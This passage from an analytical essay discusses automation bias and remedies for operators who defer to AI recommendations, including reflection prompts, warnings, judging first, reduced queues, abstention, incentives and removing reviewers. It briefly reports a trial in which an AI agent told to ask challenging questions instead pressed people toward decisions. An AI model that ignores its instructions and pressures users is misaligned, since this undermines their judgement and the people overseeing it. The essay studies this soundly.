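A score of 0 does not necessarily excuse the analyst. An analyst who has ten minutes per alert but follows every recommendation out of laziness scores 0, and so does one who follows them all because she has no time to check. The score reflects what they added, whether or not they could have added more. A saboteur who always did the opposite of what the program recommended would also score 0, because an observer could predict everything she did from the program's output. An analyst who ignored the program and tossed a coin for every alert would score 1.

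Douer and Meyer say the score measures causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility and from the duties of a person's role. But they suggest it could guide legal decisions about human responsibility. A court that treated a low score as an excuse would let off the lazy analyst and the saboteur.

In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from systems of varying ability. The experiments compared three measures of a participant's share of the contribution to the decisions: the share calculated for a perfectly rational person, the share participants actually had, and the share they thought they had. The calculated share correlated strongly with the other two, but it was less accurate for people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. These people relied on the system less than they should have, which made their share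 larger than optimal, so a larger human share can mean worse decisions.

The calculated share could help in judging an operator, because it provides the kind of benchmark Moray and Inagaki wanted for complacency. If an ideal analyst with the same time and information would have had a share of 0.3 and the real analyst had 0, the real analyst probably contributed less than she could have. But an analyst who has only a minute to look may learn almost nothing that the program has not already taken into account. The ideal analyst's share would then also be close to 0, and the real analyst could hardly have done better by trying harder. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is far more capable than the person using it, that person's share will be small even in a formally major role.

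The formula includes only the analyst and the program, and a program can't be held responsible for errors. A score near zero is therefore little help in deciding who should be. An investigator would have to look at what the managers decided, such as which program to buy and how many alerts to give one person.

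## Whether operators can be given back a real choice

The managers who decided how many alerts to give the analyst could change that number, her software, her pay or the job itself, and researchers have proposed remedies of all these kinds. An operator who is forced to rely on AI has no acceptable way to check an output, delay it, refuse it or pass it on. Some remedies would give her one. Others only ask her to think harder about outputs she still has no time to examine. If those fail, her employer has a better record of having told her to be careful, but she has no more choice than before.

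### Questions and warnings

A *reflection machine* is software that questions an operator's decision instead of recommending one. It might point out that a patient's data are inconsistent, or ask a doctor whether she has considered a less likely diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such tools because they make it harder to defer to a system without thinking.

They accept that the tools need at least a little spare time, and that people may come to answer the questions mechanically. They propose that the software ask unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the operator said. This would probably keep her more alert, but it would also take more of her time.

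Suppose the bank's analyst has to spend 20 seconds answering a question about each of her 60 alerts. That takes 20 minutes of every hour, so she can make only 8 proper checks instead of 12 and catches about one fewer error per shift. The questions would have to help her notice about one more error per shift just to make up for this.

The evidence that questions help is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment by Li and others in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites similar evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer help them spot flawed claims. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) proposes questions for doctors, but these are so far based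 on brief discussions with five researchers.

Software may also fail to ask the questions its designers intended. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI agent was instructed to ask people gently challenging questions but almost never did. It did press them to make decisions, and those who were pressed more often had more doubts afterwards.

A reflection machine could help the analyst at the quieter bank, who has ten minutes per alert and doesn't use them, but it gives the busy analyst no new alternative.

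Warnings can be quicker. A *defeater* is information that gives the operator a reason to doubt a particular output. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) suggests warning users when a case is very unlike the examples a system learned from, because the system is then more likely to be wrong. A defeater can also be evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that fit another disease. For the opioid risk scores, it could be as simple as a label on prescriptions that came from a vet.

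Buijsman and his co-authors admit that empirical evidence for defeaters is still lacking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) offers indirect support, citing five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A vet's name beside a prescription meets that condition, but a page of technical explanation probably doesn't. Romeo and Conti likewise conclude that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that overly technical ones can increase misplaced trust.

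Jovchevski and colleagues worry that too many defeaters would overload operators, who might then ignore them. The analyst at the bank can check 12 alerts an hour. If the program marked 30 an hour, she would have to choose among them and would be short of time again.

A good defeater restores a choice because it gives the operator contrary evidence they can use in seconds. At Minab, the analyst's note that the building had changed would have been a good defeater if it had appeared on the reviewer's screen. But somebody has to anticipate what could go wrong and connect the right records.

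### Judging before seeing the answer

One of the safeguards Talbert proposes for military targeting is meant to prevent anchoring. The system would show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded an initial judgement, so that she could not simply defer to a figure such as 97%. She would still have seen the recommendation, which can also anchor her judgement. Mitchell and colleagues go further and suggest that people record their own view before they see the recommendation.

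An experiment with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) supports this general approach. Three interfaces designed to make people think about the AI's explanations reduced over-reliance more than showing the explanations alone. However, the interfaces were more helpful for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective interfaces frustrating or cumbersome.

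The approach doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such techniques didn't reduce bias. Judging first also didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds.

Judging first wouldn't help the busy analyst with most alerts, because she would need five minutes in the login records to form her own judgement. With only one minute, she would be recording a guess. The rule might still protect the judgements she can make without opening anything, such as those about the logins from Lagos and Oslo, but it wouldn't give her time to make more.

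Talbert would also require whoever authorises a strike to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now, and to pause if they can't. This reverses the arrangement that Jovchevski and colleagues criticise, in which operators have to justify disagreeing with a system. Talbert also argues that people will approve targets by default if the software takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. Making both equally quick would remove a small penalty for refusing.

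The sentence itself is a weaker safeguard. Talbert concedes that writing it could become a ritual. A reviewer at Minab could have written "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility" without hesitating, because the database listed it that way. The rule may stop a thoughtless approval, but it can't show that the information is false. If an operator has no time to check, the rule mostly ensures that the error is recorded in her own words.

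Where staffing allows, he also wants one person to find targets and another to authorise attacks on them. The first person then has a real alternative, because she can pass a doubtful case to the second. The second person adds much less if she sees the same screen and has as little time.

Even a real alternative may go unused. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer. In the first two, people without an AI declined 36% and 44% of the time, whereas people who could consult one almost never did. Paying for correct answers made people more accurate but did not significantly increase how often they declined. If a bank adds an "I can't tell" button, its analysts may therefore seldom press it. The bank might do better to send certain alerts to a colleague automatically.

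### Sending people less to check

The most direct remedy for overload is to send operators no more than they can check. For the analyst, that means 12 alerts an hour. She could open the records for each one and would have a real choice about it. But the bank would still have to deal with the other 48 by hiring more analysts, letting those alerts wait or letting the program close them on its own.

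Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the load that AI agents place on people. An organisation can decide in advance which actions an agent may take without approval, and let software verify anything that doesn't need judgement. It can also group related actions, so that a developer reviews a finished piece of work once instead of approving 30 separate edits. Grouping reduces interruptions, but the developer still has 30 edits to read, and may approve them at a glance, as Hill and Gerras expect overwhelmed officers to do.

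The analyst could also check a sample of alerts chosen by risk. Alerts would be ranked by the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. An alert with a 1% chance of error and $20,000 at stake has an expected loss of $200, so the analyst should check it before one with a 10% chance and $1,000 at stake, which has an expected loss of $100.

She should also check a few of the remaining alerts at random. Suppose that each hour she checks the ten riskiest alerts and two chosen at random from the other 50. After 19 shifts she will have checked about 300 random alerts, enough to estimate how often the program is wrong about alerts that nobody would otherwise examine.

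This gives her a choice only if the bank records the other 48 alerts as unreviewed. If she still has to click "accept" on each of them, the bank has improved her checks, but she is still responsible for outputs she never saw.

### Systems that sometimes give no advice

A system can also *abstain*, giving no recommendation when it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose, and recorded an answer to each before the AI responded. One group always received advice. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI then withheld advice on two of the middle decisions.

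Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had always received advice changed 38.2% of their answers to match it, compared with 53.3% for those whose AI had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1% respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice became less willing to take it as the session went on, while those whose AI sometimes abstained did not. The group with the abstaining AI also reported less mental burden, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to this lower burden, though they estimate that it accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points.

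The experiment can't show whether abstention protects people from an AI's errors, because the advice was always sound and the AI withheld it at random. The researchers chose this design to separate people's reaction to abstention from any improvement in the advice. The result is encouraging for an employer whose experts ignore a reliable system, but it provides little evidence about operators who accept too much of an AI's advice.

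A system that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful to the analyst, since she would know which alerts needed her attention. But it would not reduce her workload, because she would still have to decide about those alerts herself. She can check only 12 alerts an hour, so if the system abstained on 30, she would have to guess about the other 18 without even a recommendation.

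### Pay and protection

Operators may also accept errors because checking costs them effort and brings them little reward. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how this can happen even when people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right, *h* the person's chance if she works alone, *s* the difference to her between a right and a wrong decision, and *k* the cost of her effort. Accepting is worth a·s to her and working alone is worth h·s − k, so she does better by accepting whenever:

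a ≥ h − k/s

Suppose an operator earns $1 for a right decision, loses $1 for a wrong one, and would pay 20 cents to avoid the effort of working out the answer herself. Then k/s is 0.1. If she would be right 80% of the time alone, she is better off accepting the answers of an AI that is right 72% of the time. An employer could correct this by paying her a bonus of k/h, here 25 cents, for each correct answer she works out herself.

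Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's label or choose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat 3p bonus if they had chosen the label themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus for choosing correctly themselves, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

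Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI. People accepted its label for 50.5% of images under ordinary pay, 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. But the flat bonus also encouraged people to open the classification screen and then enter the AI's own answer. They did this for 45.4% of images, compared with 17.3% under ordinary pay, and some admitted doing it for the money.

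Accuracy was 64.3% under ordinary pay, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images that people usually judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Holstein and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but the differences are small for groups of 60 people, and an ordinary test would probably not distinguish the one-point overall gain from chance. The evidence that the bonus changed behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improved decisions.

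The targeted bonus also slowed people down, from an average of 25.4 images in five minutes to 23.6. Multiplying these figures by the accuracy rates suggests that people got about 15.4 images right with the bonus, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay. That could be worthwhile in a hospital, where a wrong answer may be worse than a late one. But the bonus would give an analyst who must empty her queue no extra time for checking, even though it would make checking more attractive.

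Holding people accountable for their results can have a similar effect without extra pay. Jovchevski and colleagues report that when Skitka and others held people accountable for accuracy or overall performance, the participants made fewer errors of omission and commission. Feeling responsible can therefore improve decisions when the evidence is available, but not if people have no time to check it.

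Some operators, such as doctors who fear an investigation if they prescribe against a NarxCare score, need protection more than a bonus. An employer or regulator could promise not to punish operators for an override if they record a reasonable ground for it. This would almost completely restore a choice to the employee who had to keep patients' stays close to an algorithm's predictions, because she already had the records and the training, and only the risk of punishment kept her from acting on them.

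Protecting operators who override the AI has a drawback, because some overrides are wrong, as the crew of the Vincennes showed. An employer can limit this drawback by later reviewing a sample of both overrides and acceptances. Reviewing only the overrides would bring back some of the pressure to agree with the AI.

### Telling operators what they miss

Training is the usual response to operators' mistakes, and the West Point cadets' results suggest it can help. But Buijsman and his co-authors know of no results showing whether training helps people cope with AI systems that give no sign of when they are failing. They recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand, to keep the skill they need to judge its output. This gives an operator a better chance of recognising an error when she checks the output, but the practice takes time.

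Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether people catch them. At the bank, this would give the analyst the feedback she lacks, but her managers could easily misread the results. She can check only a fifth of her alerts and finds 80% of the errors in those, so she would catch about four of 25 planted errors and look careless. If her managers repeated the test with a queue short enough for her to check every alert, she would catch about 20, and they would see that the long queue had caused most of the misses.

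Managers could also track how long people spend on each review and how often they disagree with the system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. For example, an analyst who knows that quick clicks look bad can wait ten seconds before clicking.

Operators also need to know how often the system is wrong. *First Impressions* cites an experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust. This fits Talbert's proposal if the operator sees the figure after making her own judgement. But AI systems can be very confident and wildly wrong, as Buijsman and his co-authors note, so audited error rates for each type of alert would be a safer guide. They would not give the operator more time, but they would help her choose what to check and make the case for a shorter queue.

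### Slowing down, or taking the person out

Most of these remedies need time, and the best argument for slowing the whole process is that it gives operators more of it. Talbert would slow the process selectively, keeping planned strikes slow because a mistake may be irreversible. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) similarly proposes that scientists stop and question an AI's contribution before it informs a consequential decision.

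Slowing down works best when there is a fixed list of decisions. If planners have 1,000 targets, a later start gives them more time for each. But the analyst faces a steady stream of alerts. If she spent five minutes on each, the backlog would grow by 48 every hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 384 alerts would be waiting, which is 32 hours of work, and an intruder could be behind any of them. To slow down, the bank would also need more staff or fewer alerts. It could freeze transfers from an account until someone had checked it, which would make the delay safer but annoy many innocent customers.

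Delay therefore gives operators back a real choice when decisions can wait, but they have to accept whatever happens in the meantime. They may still not use the extra time, as the example of the analyst at the quieter bank shows.

The opposite answer is to remove a reviewer who can't really review. In the original queue, the analyst stops about 0.4 of the 2.4 errors an hour through random checks and almost none by clicking on the other 48 alerts. Without those clicks, the bank's records would no longer make it look as if a person had considered each case, and its managers would have to answer for the program's error rate. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that an error by a human who defers to AI is worse than the same error by an openly automatic system. Their suggestion also supports removing the reviewer, although they use it to argue for better human judgement.

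The drawback of removing the reviewer is that even an overloaded person sometimes notices what a program can't. The analyst may see two impossible logins, or take a call from a customer whose laptop has been stolen. She can also report that the program is getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues object that expecting better-aligned AI to make such oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Removing the reviewer also gives her no choice over the decisions, though it stops her from taking the blame for them. Her removal is easiest to defend where an audit has shown that errors are rare and someone can correct them afterwards, and much harder for a strike on a building or the end of a patient's care.

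An organisation can also give a person her own work instead of asking her to check the machine's. Buijsman and his co-authors describe a study of breast cancer screening by Dembrower and others, in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found signs of cancer, the patient went for further tests. This saved a great deal of work and detected more cancers. The radiologist had no recommendation to accept, so she could act on her own judgement about every scan, though she could not prevent further tests when the AI wrongly flagged a healthy woman. The bank could do something similar by letting the program close forgotten-password alerts without review and asking the analyst to look for intrusions that the program had not flagged.
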